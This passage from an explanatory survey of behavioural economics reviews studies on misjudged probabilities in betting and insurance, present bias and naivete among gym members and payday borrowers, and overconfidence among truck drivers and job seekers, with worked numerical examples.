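| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

The misjudged-odds theory did better each time, though both theories had large errors. The formula for B's chance of coming second could be wrong, for example because a beaten favourite may have been injured and so be unlikely to finish second. Snowberg and Wolfers replaced the formula with chances estimated from past races, and the misjudged-odds theory still did better for all three bets.

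They also used the odds to predict which of two horses had won a race, given that those two had taken the first two places. The predictions were positively related to the actual results when they were based on the assumption that bettors misjudge the horses' chances. Predictions based on love of risk were negatively related to the results, so they tended to point to the wrong horse.

The test depends on the shape of bettors' utility curve. If all bettors had Frank's utility, x to the power 1.1, a love of risk and misjudged odds would imply the same exacta prices for given odds on each horse. The predictions differ because the utility curve that fits the real bets has a different shape.

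The calculation above assumes that bettors misjudge each step of a combined bet separately. If they instead misjudged the chance of the whole exacta, they would treat a 1 in 50 exacta like a 1 in 50 horse, and prices would be the same as if they loved risk. So the results count against this kind of misjudgment as well as against love of risk.

Snowberg and Wolfers acknowledge a third explanation, that bettors may know a horse has an 8% chance of winning and still give it a weight of 10% when they decide. Economists call this probability weighting, and it is central to prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Such a bettor has correct beliefs, so telling her the horse's true chance would not change what she does. Snowberg and Wolfers write that neither "risk-love" nor "misperceptions" is an accurate label, because each covers several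 theories.

### Insurance deductibles: wrong beliefs or extra weight on small chances?

A deductible is the part of a loss that an insured household pays itself. Many households pay a lot extra for a low deductible, even though they rarely make a claim. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) asked how much of this choice comes from ordinary risk aversion and how much from treating claims as more likely than they are.

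The study used the choices of 4,170 American households that had bought both car and home insurance from one company. Each household chose a deductible for collision damage to the car, for other damage to the car, and for the home, and the data included the exact menu of prices it had faced. The researchers estimated each household's true chance of a claim from the company's records on more than 400,000 households. The average annual chance was 6.9% for collision, 2.1% for other car damage and 8.4% for the home.

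The researchers wrote Ω(μ) for the chance a household acts on when its true chance is μ. They could separate this from risk aversion because the menus offered more than two deductibles. Suppose a household with a 5% chance of a claim pays $200 for a policy with a $1,000 deductible and would pay at most $50 more to reduce it to $500. Two explanations fit:

- The household is not averse to risk but acts as if the chance were 10%, so the reduction is worth 10% of $500. It would then pay another $25 to go from $500 to $250, which is 10% of $250.
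- The household acts on the correct 5% and is averse to risk. Larger losses hurt it disproportionately, so the reduction from $500 to $250 is worth less to it, and it would pay only $18.61.

The company did not record the most each household would have paid, so the researchers inferred it from how choices differed among households that faced different prices and risks. This required assuming that some of the price differences were unrelated to the households' tastes.

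"The Nature of Risk Preferences" found that households choosing insurance deductibles acted as if a 2% chance of a claim were 8%, a 5% chance were 11% and a 10% chance were 16%. For most households, these distortions mattered more than risk aversion. With a 5% chance of a claim, a household with no distortion or risk aversion would pay $25 to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500. The estimated risk aversion alone raises this to about $35, the distortion alone to about $56, and both together to about $75.

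The pattern persisted when the researchers allowed for differences in household tastes and risks the company could not see, and when they used a different utility function. The estimate of risk aversion was much less stable. The model also leaves much unexplained, since in simulations the random element it adds to each decision changed the chosen deductible about half the time.

Barseghyan and colleagues also considered whether dislike of losses or disappointment could produce the same pattern without distorted probabilities. Under the theories they tested, households should act as if tiny chances were close to zero. In the data, households acted as if even the smallest chances were well above zero. These theories therefore cannot explain the results alone, though they may contribute.

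But Barseghyan and colleagues could not tell whether a household that acts as if its 2% chance of a claim were 8% believes the chance is 8%, or knows it is 2% and gives it extra weight. They say the distinction does not matter for predicting simple insurance choices. It does matter for policy, because teaching households their true risks is a good remedy for wrong beliefs but may do nothing for households that deliberately overweight small chances.

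Nobody asked these households how likely they thought a claim was. If most had said about 2% while paying as if it were 8%, probability weighting would be the better explanation. Better menus of plans would not remove the need to ask. *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* (Starc, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) shows how to separate perceived risk from taste for risk using only people's choices of plan, without claims records or an assumption of rational expectations. But a household that gives a 2% chance the weight of 8% would choose the same plans as one that believes the chance is 8%, so these choices can't distinguish the two unless the researcher rules out probability weighting in advance.

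### What structural models add

Barseghyan and colleagues' estimates, like those of any structural study, depend on the model's assumptions. DellaVigna warns in his 2018 chapter that the reported margin of error does not account for errors in those assumptions. He recommends testing whether a model predicts data not used to estimate it, and notes that this has sometimes distinguished between two models that fitted the original data equally well. Snowberg and Wolfers did something similar when they used prices from bets on the winner to predict the prices of exactas.

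Recent work has tried to recover beliefs and tastes together. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who start with a possibly wrong belief and learn more only if the effort seems worthwhile. In the simplest version, where people with the same observed circumstances do not differ in hidden ways, a researcher who has worked out their tastes can also work out their starting belief. Working out the tastes is harder, because a researcher who doesn't know the starting belief can recover only some features of one part of the utility function.

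*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) is more discouraging. It finds that choices under uncertainty can reveal precisely how much a person values each option overall but little about how that value divides into beliefs and utilities, because a change in one can nearly cancel a change in the other. The same problem arose in the algebra at the start of this section, and it persists in a statistical model where the cancellation is only approximate.

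### Can a suitable belief explain anything?

An economist who is free to assign beliefs to people can explain almost any choice. If someone accepts a venture that costs $1 and pays $3 if it succeeds, the economist can say she thought its chance of success was at least one third, and if she declines, that she thought it was lower. Because this explanation fits either choice, it is not evidence of optimism. But no belief would justify a choice that is worse than an alternative whatever happens, such as paying $1 for a venture that returns at most 90 cents.

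This is a good reason to be wary of adding wrong beliefs to a model just because it fits badly. Assuming rational expectations avoids the problem by tying beliefs to the facts, but researchers can still adjust tastes to make the model fit. Manski shows how this can go wrong in studies of education. Suppose young people ignore their own ability when they estimate how much a degree would raise their pay. A researcher who assumes they consider it may find that their decisions do not follow the returns she calculated, and wrongly conclude that they don't care about money.

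Measuring beliefs limits how freely we can explain a choice. If Eva says 35% and Frank says 30%, nobody can attribute Frank's decision to optimism without explaining away his answer. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution must use evidence beyond choices, such as what people say they would prefer in imagined situations. He describes a political expert who is sure that a certain candidate will win, and who thinks the win would be so disastrous that money would then mean nothing to her. She would not bet on the candidate at any odds, so her bets would mislead anyone trying to infer her forecast, though asking her might reveal it.

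A stated belief is even weaker evidence if the person has already made her decision. Someone who has put money into a venture has a reason to exaggerate its chances, to others and to herself. Researchers should therefore ask for her forecast before she invests, and then compare it with how such ventures turn out.

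## Do consumers misjudge their own future behaviour?

Many purchases require consumers to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they will go to a gym or how much they will borrow on a credit card. Economists mostly attribute errors in these predictions to naivete, which DellaVigna also used to explain why employees put off joining a retirement plan. The evidence for naivete is strong among gym members but weak among experienced payday borrowers.

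### Wanting to go, expecting to go and staying at home

Economists usually describe present bias with the (β, δ) model, which David Laibson, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin brought into wide use in the 1990s. At time t, a person adds up her present and future utility like this:

U(t) = u(t) + βδ·u(t+1) + βδ²·u(t+2) + …

Here δ is the ordinary discount factor, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the weight a person gives to everything that is not immediate. DellaVigna also uses β̂, the value she expects her own β to have in the future. If β̂ equals β, she understands her present bias, and economists call her sophisticated. If β̂ is 1, she is fully naive. If β̂ is between β and 1, she is partially naive.

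Suppose a gym visit takes Iris 6 units of effort on the day and brings her 10 units of health later. Let δ be 1, β be 0.5 and β̂ be 0.8.

- The day before, both the effort and the health lie in the future, so she halves both. The visit is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, and she wants to go.
- When she predicts what she will do tomorrow, she uses 0.8. She gets −6 + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and she expects to go.
- On the day, the effort is immediate and only the health is halved. She gets −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, and she stays at home.

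Iris would make the same wrong forecast with any β̂ above 0.6. If she knew that her β was 0.5, she would expect to stay at home and might look for a way to make herself go.

Now suppose the effort is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 each day. Iris would like to go every day and expects to go on 80% of days, but she goes on 50%. Over a 30-day month, she forecasts 24 visits and makes 15.

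With borrowing, people make the opposite error because the pleasure comes before the repayment. Suppose a loan is worth 6 to Iris now and repaying it costs her 10 later. She predicts that she will refuse it (6 − 8 = −2), but when the time comes she accepts (6 − 5 = 1). Naive people should therefore overestimate how much they will exercise and underestimate how much they will borrow.

### Why did health-club members pay $17 a visit?

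DellaVigna and Malmendier's *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006) used electronic card records to track the visits of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. At the two more expensive clubs, members could pay $70 to $85 a month with no charge per visit, pay for a year at the price of ten months, or buy ten visits for $100. Employers subsidised many memberships, so the main analysis covers the 866 people who chose the monthly contract and paid at least $70 themselves.

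In their first six months, the gym members on monthly contracts paid about $75 a month and went 4.4 times a month on average. That is just over $17 a visit, compared with $10 a visit on a ten-visit pass. At $75 a month, the contract was cheaper than the pass only for people who went at least eight times a month. About 80% of the members would have saved money by buying passes for the same visits. Those who joined in the first six months of the data paid an average of $1,423 over their whole membership, $614 more than they would have paid with passes.

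Members might have overestimated how often they would go, but they might also have been buying commitment. Suppose a member knows that she gives later benefits only half their weight (β = 0.5). A visit takes effort equivalent to $4, has a door price of $3 and brings a benefit worth $10 later. On the day, the benefit feels like $5, which is less than the $7 total of effort and price, so she stays at home. If the visit is free, she weighs the $5 against only the $4 of effort, and she goes. A flat fee that works out at $4 a visit is then a good deal for her, although it is more than the door price. She can choose it while correctly forecasting how often she will go.

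DellaVigna and Malmendier collected other evidence on which the two explanations disagree:

| Finding | If members were buying commitment | If members overestimated their future self-control |
|---|---|---|
| Members paid $17 a visit when $10 was on offer | Expected | Expected |
| People surveyed forecast 9.5 visits a month, and members made 4.2 | Forecasts should be right | Expected |
| Members waited 2.3 full months after their last visit before cancelling | The delay should be about two weeks at most | Expected if β is about 0.7 |
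| Monthly members were 17% more likely than annual members to be enrolled after a year | Annual members should stay longer, since they were keener | Expected, since only the monthly contract renewed itself |

The survey is the most direct evidence but also the weakest. DellaVigna and Malmendier interviewed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall, not the members whose visits they had recorded, and some may have said how often they hoped to go rather than how often they expected to. When asked to imagine that they expected to go five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the ten-visit pass to a $70 monthly contract. That fits the view that most people choose the monthly contract because they expect to go more often.

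Cancelling a gym membership takes a letter or a trip to the club today and saves money later, so a naive member keeps planning to do it tomorrow. Members spent an average of $187 on fees between their last visit and cancelling. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated that someone who understood her present bias would cancel within 15 days on average, even with a β as low as 0.5. The annual contract, by contrast, expired automatically, so the same procrastination saved its members money. Members who had paid the most per visit also tended to wait the longest before cancelling, which suggests that one trait explains both.

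Pressure from sales staff could explain the choice of contract and perhaps some of the delay. Staff might also have kept quiet about the passes, so DellaVigna and Malmendier looked at members of one health insurer, which told customers they could pay $6 a visit. Those who took the monthly contract still paid about $10 a visit. The data do not show whether members misjudged their self-control, however. A member who expected to be better organised next month, with more free evenings, would also overestimate her visits and delay cancelling.

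### Comparing forecasts with visits

Later researchers asked for forecasts from people whose visits they could count. Paying these people for accuracy could change how often they went, because someone who earns money for correctly forecasting ten visits has a reason to go ten times.

Acland and Levy, in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance* (2015), found that 120 students and staff at Berkeley who did not exercise regularly greatly overestimated how often they would go to the gym. They asked people for predictions directly, and also asked how much they valued coupons that paid between $1 and $7 for each visit in a particular week. A person who values a $2 coupon at $6, for example, expects to go about three times. The two methods gave similar answers. Half the group could then earn $100 for making eight visits in a month. Before that month, people's predictions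 were 2.5 to 5.5 times their actual later attendance. After it, they were still 2 to 4 times actual attendance. Some of the early error may have come from underestimating how busy the semester would be.

Acland and Levy also reported that the $100 payment raised attendance for some weeks after it ended. They interpreted this increase as a habit, though it had largely faded after the winter break. *Comment on "Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance"* found that this result depended on misreported estimates and disappeared when the estimates were corrected. The gap between forecast and actual visits is a separate finding.

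Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, ran a larger experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. The members forecast 11.5 visits over the next four weeks without payment, and those who were not paid went 7.2 times. With a payment of $7 a visit, they forecast 17.7 visits and made 13.3. They predicted the effect of the money almost exactly, expecting it to add 6.2 visits when it added 6.1, but they overestimated how often they would go with or without it. They had gone 6.9 times in the previous four weeks, so their past attendance would have been a much better forecast.

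Carrera and colleagues estimated β at 0.55 and the believed β̂ at 0.84, so the members were aware of only part of their present bias. Some of this awareness showed in how they valued the payments. An extra $1 a visit is worth about $8 to someone who expects to go eight times. On average, members would give up more than the extra money they expected to earn to get the higher payment, as if they valued the push to go. The researchers estimated that members valued this push at $1.78 for each extra visit.

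The researchers also tested a common sign of self-awareness, the willingness to accept a commitment contract. Gym members chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they went at least 12 times in four weeks. Nearly half (49%) chose the conditional payment, though the condition could only lose them money. But when offered $80 on condition that they went less often than a set number of times, between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the number. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, which makes no sense as self-control. Some members must have chosen carelessly or accepted the contracts because they were new.

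Showing gym members a graph of their past visits did not change their forecasts. In later rounds, members also had to work out their weekly average from the graph, and they read that earlier participants had overestimated their visits by about one a week. Forecasts then fell, though they were still too high, and fewer members accepted contracts to go more often. If people accepted these contracts because they understood their self-control problems, understanding them better should have led more people to accept. At least some of those who accept such contracts seem to be too sure that they will meet the conditions.

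### Do borrowers expect to stay in debt?

In the late 1990s Lawrence Ausubel studied a credit card company that had mailed offers with randomly varied interest rates. DellaVigna's survey compares three of the offers:

| Offer | First six months | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.9% | 16% |
| Lower introductory rate | 4.9% | 16% |
| Lower later rate | 6.9% | 14% |

Customers borrowed about $2,000 on average in the first six months and $1,000 in the following fifteen. At those balances, the lower introductory rate saves about $20 (half a year at 2% of $2,000) and the lower later rate saves about $25 (a year and a quarter at 2% of $1,000). People who forecast their borrowing correctly should therefore have preferred the lower later rate, but the lower introductory rate attracted about 2.5 times as many extra customers as the lower later rate did.

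The natural reading is that people expected to have paid off the card, or moved the debt elsewhere, by the time the introductory rate ended. Because the offers were assigned at random, differences between the groups of recipients cannot explain the result, but inattention could. Someone who reads only the large print would respond the same way without having any view about her future borrowing, and nobody asked the recipients to predict their borrowing.

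*Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2021) studies whether payday borrowers misjudge their own future borrowing. Payday loans are small loans due on the borrower's next payday. They typically cost $15 per $100 for two weeks, an annual rate of 391%. Critics argue that borrowers expect to repay quickly but then have to borrow repeatedly. The researchers surveyed 1,205 customers in 41 shops of a large lender in Indiana, and tracked their borrowing through a state database covering every payday lender.

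On average, the customers gave themselves a 70% chance of borrowing again within eight weeks. In the group that received no reward, 74% did. The researchers had also asked 103 people who knew the industry or behavioural economics to predict the result. On average, they expected borrowers to underestimate their chance of borrowing again by 30 percentage points, but the actual error was 4 points.

Accuracy varied with borrowing experience. People who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points, while the rest were right on average. The more experienced borrowers may have learned from their earlier loans. But the comparison may also partly reflect which customers kept borrowing, since anyone who borrowed once, misjudged it and never returned could not be in the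 experienced group.

Payday borrowers were present-biased. Allcott and colleagues offered them $100 for staying out of payday debt for eight weeks and asked how much guaranteed money they would take instead. Someone without present bias who expects the offer to raise her chance of staying out of debt from 30% to 50% should value it at about $40, which is $100 times the average of the two chances. The borrowers valued it 30% more than this reasoning implies, even though their dislike of risk should have lowered their valuations. They seem to have known about their present bias and wanted help with it.

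Laboratory work suggests a different pattern. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2019) had about 100 people do tedious transcription for pay. The participants chose how much work to do on the same day and on later days, and predicted their own later choices. They chose less work when they had to do it at once, but their predictions hardly allowed for this. The three studies that estimated both numbers compare as follows:

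| People studied | Present bias (β) | Believed present bias (β̂) |
|---|---|---|
| Gym members (Carrera and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Payday borrowers (Allcott and colleagues) | 0.74 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.87 |
| Laboratory workers (Augenblick and Rabin) | About 0.83 | About 1 |

The borrowers and the laboratory workers had similar present bias but very different beliefs about it. Present-biased people are therefore not always naive, and a researcher who assumes full naivete for convenience may be badly wrong about a particular market. Allcott and colleagues suggest that payday borrowers know themselves better because the stakes are high, the feedback is clear and they make the decision repeatedly. The gym members complicate that explanation, since they also had plenty of feedback and still forecast far too many visits.

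### Strangers are too hopeful as well

One explanation for naivete is that people overrate their willpower because they enjoy thinking well of themselves. If that were the only cause, strangers with no reason to flatter a person should forecast her behaviour without this error. In psychologists' laboratory studies, observers have usually been less optimistic about a person than she is about herself.

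Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, tested this on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events with play money. The price of a bet can be read as the crowd's estimate of its probability. Some users open markets about their own goals, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. In 6,150 of these markets, the final prices implied that the named outcome would happen 49.4% of the time, but it happened only 45.0% of the time. The gap was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for markets about outside events such as elections.

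The gap was larger in markets where the person concerned never traded, so people betting on themselves did not cause it. In those markets, excluding questions about outcomes the person would not want, observers raised the price by 0.7 points on the first day. They lowered prices in markets on outside events by 4.3 points, although both kinds of outcome happened a little under 40% of the time. Observers seem to have considered how often similar events happen when judging outside events, but not when judging somebody's plan.

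Self-flattery therefore cannot be the only reason for excessive faith in people's plans. Strangers may treat a stated goal as evidence of what will happen because they know little else about the person, or they may share the person's hopes. Markets on outcomes the person would not want, such as a relapse or an illness, showed almost no overpricing. Both explanations are consistent with this result, which comes from only 294 markets.

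The study did not record what the people themselves believed, so self-flattery may still add to their error. Lack of information does not explain the gym members' error either, because they knew how often they had been going. It seems that people can give too much weight to both their own plans and other people's, for partly different reasons. The study's bets were also in play money, and real stakes might attract traders who would correct the prices.

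### Contracts for customers who misjudge themselves

In DellaVigna and Malmendier's 2004 model, a health club gains from a flat fee and cheap visits whether or not its customers understand their present bias. A version of Iris's example puts numbers on this. Each visit costs the club $2. The effort of a visit varies evenly from $0 to $10 a day, the later benefit is worth $10, and the customer's β is 0.5. A naive customer thinks her β is 0.8, and a sophisticated one knows it is 0.5. The club has no rivals and charges the highest flat fee the customer will accept, with visits either free or $2 each:

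| | Free visits | $2 a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which either customer goes | 50% | 30% |
| Highest daily fee, naive customer | $4.80 | $3.00 |
| Highest daily fee, sophisticated customer | $3.75 | $1.95 |
| Club's daily profit, naive customer | $3.80 | $3.00 |
| Club's daily profit, sophisticated customer | $2.75 | $1.95 |

The club earns 80 cents a day more from either type of customer if it makes visits free. Whether or not visits are free, the naive customer pays $1.05 a day more than the contract is worth to her because she misjudges her future behaviour. Competition would lower the fees, but she would still be likely to pick the wrong contract if offered several.

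Automatic renewal is better evidence of what customers believe. A sophisticated customer knows that she will put off cancelling, so she will pay less for a contract that exploits the delay. A naive customer ignores the clause because she expects to cancel in time. When DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 97 health clubs around Boston, 87 offered a monthly contract that charged the customer until she cancelled. For goods that bring pleasure first and costs later, such as credit, the model predicts the opposite price structure. Firms make the start cheap or free and charge above cost for later use, because naive customers underestimate how much they will use the product.

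Mobile phone companies used to exploit a different error. A typical plan included a fixed number of minutes and charged steeply for any more. Suppose Jo uses 190 minutes in half of all months and 390 in the others. She knows that her average is 290 but believes she always stays close to it. A plan with 300 minutes costs $40 and charges 40 cents for each extra minute, and a plan with 500 minutes costs $55. Jo picks the $40 plan. In heavy months she uses 90 extra minutes and pays $36 for them, so her bill averages $58. Her forecast is right on average, so her only mistake is overprecision.

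Michael Grubb and Matthew Osborne (2015) estimated a model of plan choice and calling from customers' phone bills. They found that the average customer underestimated how much her usage varied, as Jo did, and also underestimated her average usage. Together the errors cost a customer about $42 a year. Grubb and Osborne inferred these beliefs from customers' plan choices and calls, not from stated forecasts, so the figure depends on their model.

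They then used the model to judge an agreement under which American phone companies would warn customers who had used up their allowance. If prices stayed the same, the warnings would help people like Jo. But phone companies would earn less from extra minutes, so they would raise their monthly fees. Grubb and Osborne calculated that the average customer would be about $33 a year worse off. If customers had correct beliefs about their usage, the warnings would make almost no difference.

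## Are workers and job seekers too optimistic about jobs and pay?

Workers have to forecast their own behaviour as well as things that employers decide, such as whether they will be hired and what they will be paid. Researchers who compared such forecasts with what later happened found that truck drivers expected to drive more miles than they did, and many unemployed people expected to find work sooner than they did. Employees of low-paying firms, however, were too pessimistic about what other employers would pay.

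### Truck drivers' forecasts of their own mileage

Hoffman and Burks (2020), in *Worker overconfidence*, followed 895 newly trained drivers for up to two years at a large American trucking firm that paid by the mile. Each week, the researchers asked drivers, through the computers in their trucks, how many paid miles they expected to run in the next pay week, then compared the answers with the firm's records.

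At first, drivers overestimated their weekly mileage by an average of about 500 miles, or about 25% of average mileage. After 100 weeks, they still overestimated it by an average of 150 to 200 miles. Individual drivers overestimated in 65% of weeks and underestimated in the rest, because weather, traffic and the loads they were given made mileage vary a lot.

Hoffman and Burks tested whether drivers were reporting their hopes, or the mileage they would reach if nothing went wrong, instead of what they expected. They randomly offered some of 272 drivers at another firm up to $10 a week for accurate forecasts, and later offered some of them up to $50. Neither payment changed the forecasts significantly. The estimates are imprecise enough that the larger payment could have lowered forecasts by as much as 181 miles. But the average error was 250 miles, so hopeful answers cannot explain all of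 it.

Drivers answered only 28% of the weekly questions, but giving more weight to the kinds of drivers who rarely answered made little difference to the results. The error was also similar among drivers who stayed for at least 75 weeks, so changes in who was still at the firm did not cause it.

To explain why the error faded so slowly, Hoffman and Burks fitted a model of learning. Leaving out the gradual improvement that comes with practice, a driver's forecast after n weeks is:

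forecast = (1 − w) · starting belief + w · average mileage so far

w = n·v / (n·v + e)

The estimated standard deviation of ability across drivers is 292 miles a week, and that of weekly luck is 708, so after 20 weeks a driver should give his own record a weight of 0.77. Drivers gave it only 0.38, as if they thought luck varied more than twice as much as it did. The average driver could manage 1,993 miles a week and began by expecting 674 more. After 20 weeks he still expected about 420 too many, but with the correct weight the error would have been about 150. Drivers who were too sure of their starting belief would learn just as slowly, so we can't tell from the forecasts alone whether they misjudged luck.

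### How overconfidence kept drivers in the job

The firm paid for the training new drivers needed to get a commercial licence, which often cost several thousand dollars at a private school. In return, drivers agreed to stay for a year or pay a penalty of $3,500 to $4,000, though the firm collected only about 30% of the penalties owed. The firm lost its investment when drivers left early, so it benefited if they expected to earn a lot by staying.

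Among drivers with the same average mileage so far, those who forecast 100 more miles a week were about 6% less likely to quit in any given week. This could be because people who enjoy trucking both expect to drive more and stay longer. The model allows some drivers to like the job more than others, and estimates how much they like it from how long they stay given their mileage. A version in which tastes differ but drivers start with correct beliefs fitted the timing of quits much worse. This suggests that drivers start with wrong beliefs, but Hoffman and Burks still describe the link between forecasts and quitting as a correlation. They also told some drivers at the second firm that truckers tend to overestimate their mileage. Those drivers lowered their forecasts, but the effect seemed to fade, so Hoffman and Burks could not test whether changing beliefs changes quitting.

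They then used the model to simulate what would happen over 110 weeks if drivers' starting beliefs were more accurate:

| | Beliefs as estimated | Error halved | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit per driver | $4,099 | $2,747 | $1,142 |
| Driver's welfare, in dollars | $56,856 | $58,461 | $59,448 |
| Drivers still at the firm at week 60 | 41% | 32% | 24% |

If drivers had correct beliefs about their earnings, the firm would lose almost three quarters of its profit per driver, and drivers would be about 5% better off. These figures assume that drivers overrate their earnings in trucking but not in other jobs. Someone who overrated her earnings equally everywhere would have no reason to stay in trucking too long. The assumption is plausible because drivers' estimates of what they could have earned elsewhere were no higher than the pay of similar people in a national survey. The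 simulation also holds the firm's offer fixed. If firms made so little from training drivers with correct beliefs, they might train fewer people, and some workers could lose more than they gained.

The penalties also help the firm. In *Training Contracts, Employee Turnover, and the Returns from Firm-Sponsored General Training*, Hoffman and Burks used changes in the company's contracts to measure the penalties' effect. Two contracts with penalties significantly reduced quitting. In simulations, these contracts raised the firm's profit from training and lowered workers' welfare compared with having no contract.

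### When would an employer want overconfident staff?

Overconfidence can also make performance pay cheaper for an employer. Suppose Nora thinks she has an 80% chance of reaching a sales target, while her employer knows the true chance is 60%. A $1,000 bonus for reaching the target is worth $800 to her if she cares only about the average payment, but it costs the employer $600 on average. The employer can replace $800 of her salary with the bonus and save an average of $200. Stock options for ordinary employees may appeal to firms for the same reason.

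But an overconfident worker may also need a smaller bonus. Suppose Nora dislikes extra effort as much as losing $100, and the effort would raise her chance of reaching the target by 10 percentage points. If she knew this, she would need a $1,000 bonus to make the effort. If she thinks it would add 20 points, $500 is enough. Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa list whether to give overconfident workers stronger or weaker incentives as one of the main questions in this field. In Nora's case, the answer depends on which of her beliefs is wrong.

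Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, asks when a firm would choose an employee who is overprecise, meaning too sure of her information. In his model, the employee makes a decision for the firm based on evidence the firm cannot see. The two agree on how often each situation occurs, but they may want different decisions. The firm can choose among employees who interpret the same evidence differently.

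In one of his examples, a manager decides a subordinate's reward and dislikes giving low rewards. Suppose the right pay rise is $0 for a weak worker and $10 a day for a strong one, and half of workers are strong. The manager would prefer to give the weak worker $4 and the strong one $10. She sees a review that is right 75% of the time.

| | After a bad review | After a good review |
|---|---|---|
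| Rise the firm would choose | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| Rise from a manager who knows the review is 75% accurate | $5.50 | $8.50 |
| Rise from a manager who thinks it is about 92% accurate | $4.50 | $9.50 |

Both managers give $2 too much on average. The well-informed manager gives $3 too much after a bad review and $1 too much after a good one, while the overprecise manager gives $2 too much after either. In the model, the firm's losses grow faster than the size of the error, so it prefers the overprecise manager. She trusts the review too much, which partly offsets her reluctance to act on it.

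Espitia proves that a well-calibrated employee is best only if the evidence does not affect the expected gap between what the employee and the firm want. If the manager were instead too harsh on weak workers and too generous to strong ones, the firm would want her to trust the review less. If the firm would need a very underconfident employee, it does better to make the decision itself. The paper is theoretical and gives no evidence that firms hire this way. It is also about overprecision, whereas the truck drivers' main error was overestimation.

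### How long do the unemployed expect to search?

Spinnewijn (2015), in *Unemployed but optimistic*, used a survey of people in Michigan and Maryland who had lost their jobs between 1996 and 1998. All had been unemployed for less than 15 weeks when they joined, had a partner, and did not expect their old employer to rehire them. On average, they expected to be working again in 6.8 weeks, but it took them at least 23 weeks. The 23-week figure is an underestimate because 14% had not found work by the last interview, and Spinnewijn counted their search as ending that day. Half of the job seekers needed more than three months, though only one in ten had expected to. US unemployment was falling in these years, so an unforeseen recession does not explain the gap.

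The wording of the survey question may explain part of job seekers' apparent optimism about how soon they will find work. The survey asked for a single number of weeks, and people may not have given the average wait they expected. If a job seeker has the same chance of being hired every week, the median wait is about 30% shorter than the average, and the most likely week is the next one. More than 80% of people underestimated their wait, but only about half would have done so if they had reported correct medians. A person who named the most likely week, however, could give a very low number without being too optimistic. Asking for the percentage chance of being hired within a set period avoids this problem.

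*Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects* (Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa, 2021) used such questions, mainly from a New York Fed survey that interviewed people every month for up to a year and asked the unemployed to estimate their chance of finding a job within three months. Job seekers who completed the next three monthly interviews had overestimated their chance by 8 percentage points on average, a much smaller error than Spinnewijn's comparison suggests. People in their first three months of unemployment were right on average, so the overall error came largely from the long-term unemployed. If people had simply been reporting their hopes, the newly unemployed should have overestimated their chances too.

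The answers also predicted who would find work. People who rated their chance 10 percentage points higher were on average about 6 points more likely to find a job. But those who gave the lowest chances were too pessimistic, and those who gave higher ones were too optimistic.

### Falling chances or a changing group?

People who have been unemployed for longer are less likely to find work in the following months. Their own chances may have fallen, perhaps because they lost skills or because employers distrust long gaps in employment. But people with the best chances also find jobs first, so those still unemployed had worse chances from the start.

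Suppose 50 job seekers have a 60% chance of finding work in any three months, and another 50 have a 20% chance. Those with good chances think they have 50%, and those with poor chances think they have 30%. Nobody's chances or beliefs ever change:

| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with good chances still looking | 50 | 20 | 8 |
| People with poor chances still looking | 50 | 40 | 32 |
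| Average true chance | 40% | 33% | 28% |
| Average stated chance | 40% | 37% | 34% |

The average chance falls although nobody's own chance does. The group also becomes too optimistic, although nobody becomes more hopeful.

Mueller and colleagues separate the two causes with this formula, where T is a person's true chance in one period, T′ is her chance in the next, and both averages on the right are taken over everyone looking in the first period:

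fall in the group's average = average of (T − T′) + cov(T, T′) / (1 − average of T)

The first term is the true fall in people's own chances. The second is the effect of early departures, which is larger when people's chances differ more and those differences last longer. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is 0.04 / 0.6, or 6.7 percentage points.

Researchers cannot observe a person's chance of finding a job, only whether she found one. But if people's forecasts predict who will find work, their chances must have differed beforehand. The variance of true chances must be at least cov(Z, F)² / var(Z), where Z is the forecast and F is 1 for people who found work and 0 for the others. The observed job-finding rate fell by 17 percentage points between the first three months of unemployment and the next three. If the differences between people were permanent, the variation detected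 from forecasts would account for at least 8.9 of those points. Adding a second forecast and facts such as age and education raises this minimum to 15.1. Forecasts made three months earlier predicted job finding almost as well as new ones, which suggests that most of the differences last.

In Mueller and colleagues' full model, 85% of the decline in job-finding rates over a spell of unemployment occurs because people with better chances find work sooner. The standard error is 36 percentage points, so a large part of the decline could instead come from a fall in each person's own chances.

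In the New York Fed survey, individuals' stated chances of finding a job did not fall significantly as their own search went on. In a survey of unemployment benefit recipients in New Jersey in 2009 and 2010, individuals' stated chances rose by about 2 percentage points a month. One might expect job seekers to lose confidence after months of failure even if their true chances had not changed, because failure is evidence that those chances were never good.

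Selective dropout could bias both surveys. In the New York Fed survey, people who completed the follow-up interviews had reported the same average chance of finding a job, 49%, as those who did not. In New Jersey, more hopeful people were more likely to miss interviews, so the researchers relied mainly on the New York Fed data to compare beliefs with outcomes.

### What optimism means for search and unemployment insurance

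Spinnewijn distinguishes between baseline beliefs, about the chance of finding a job at a given level of effort, and control beliefs, about how much that chance would rise with extra effort. The two kinds of belief affect different decisions.

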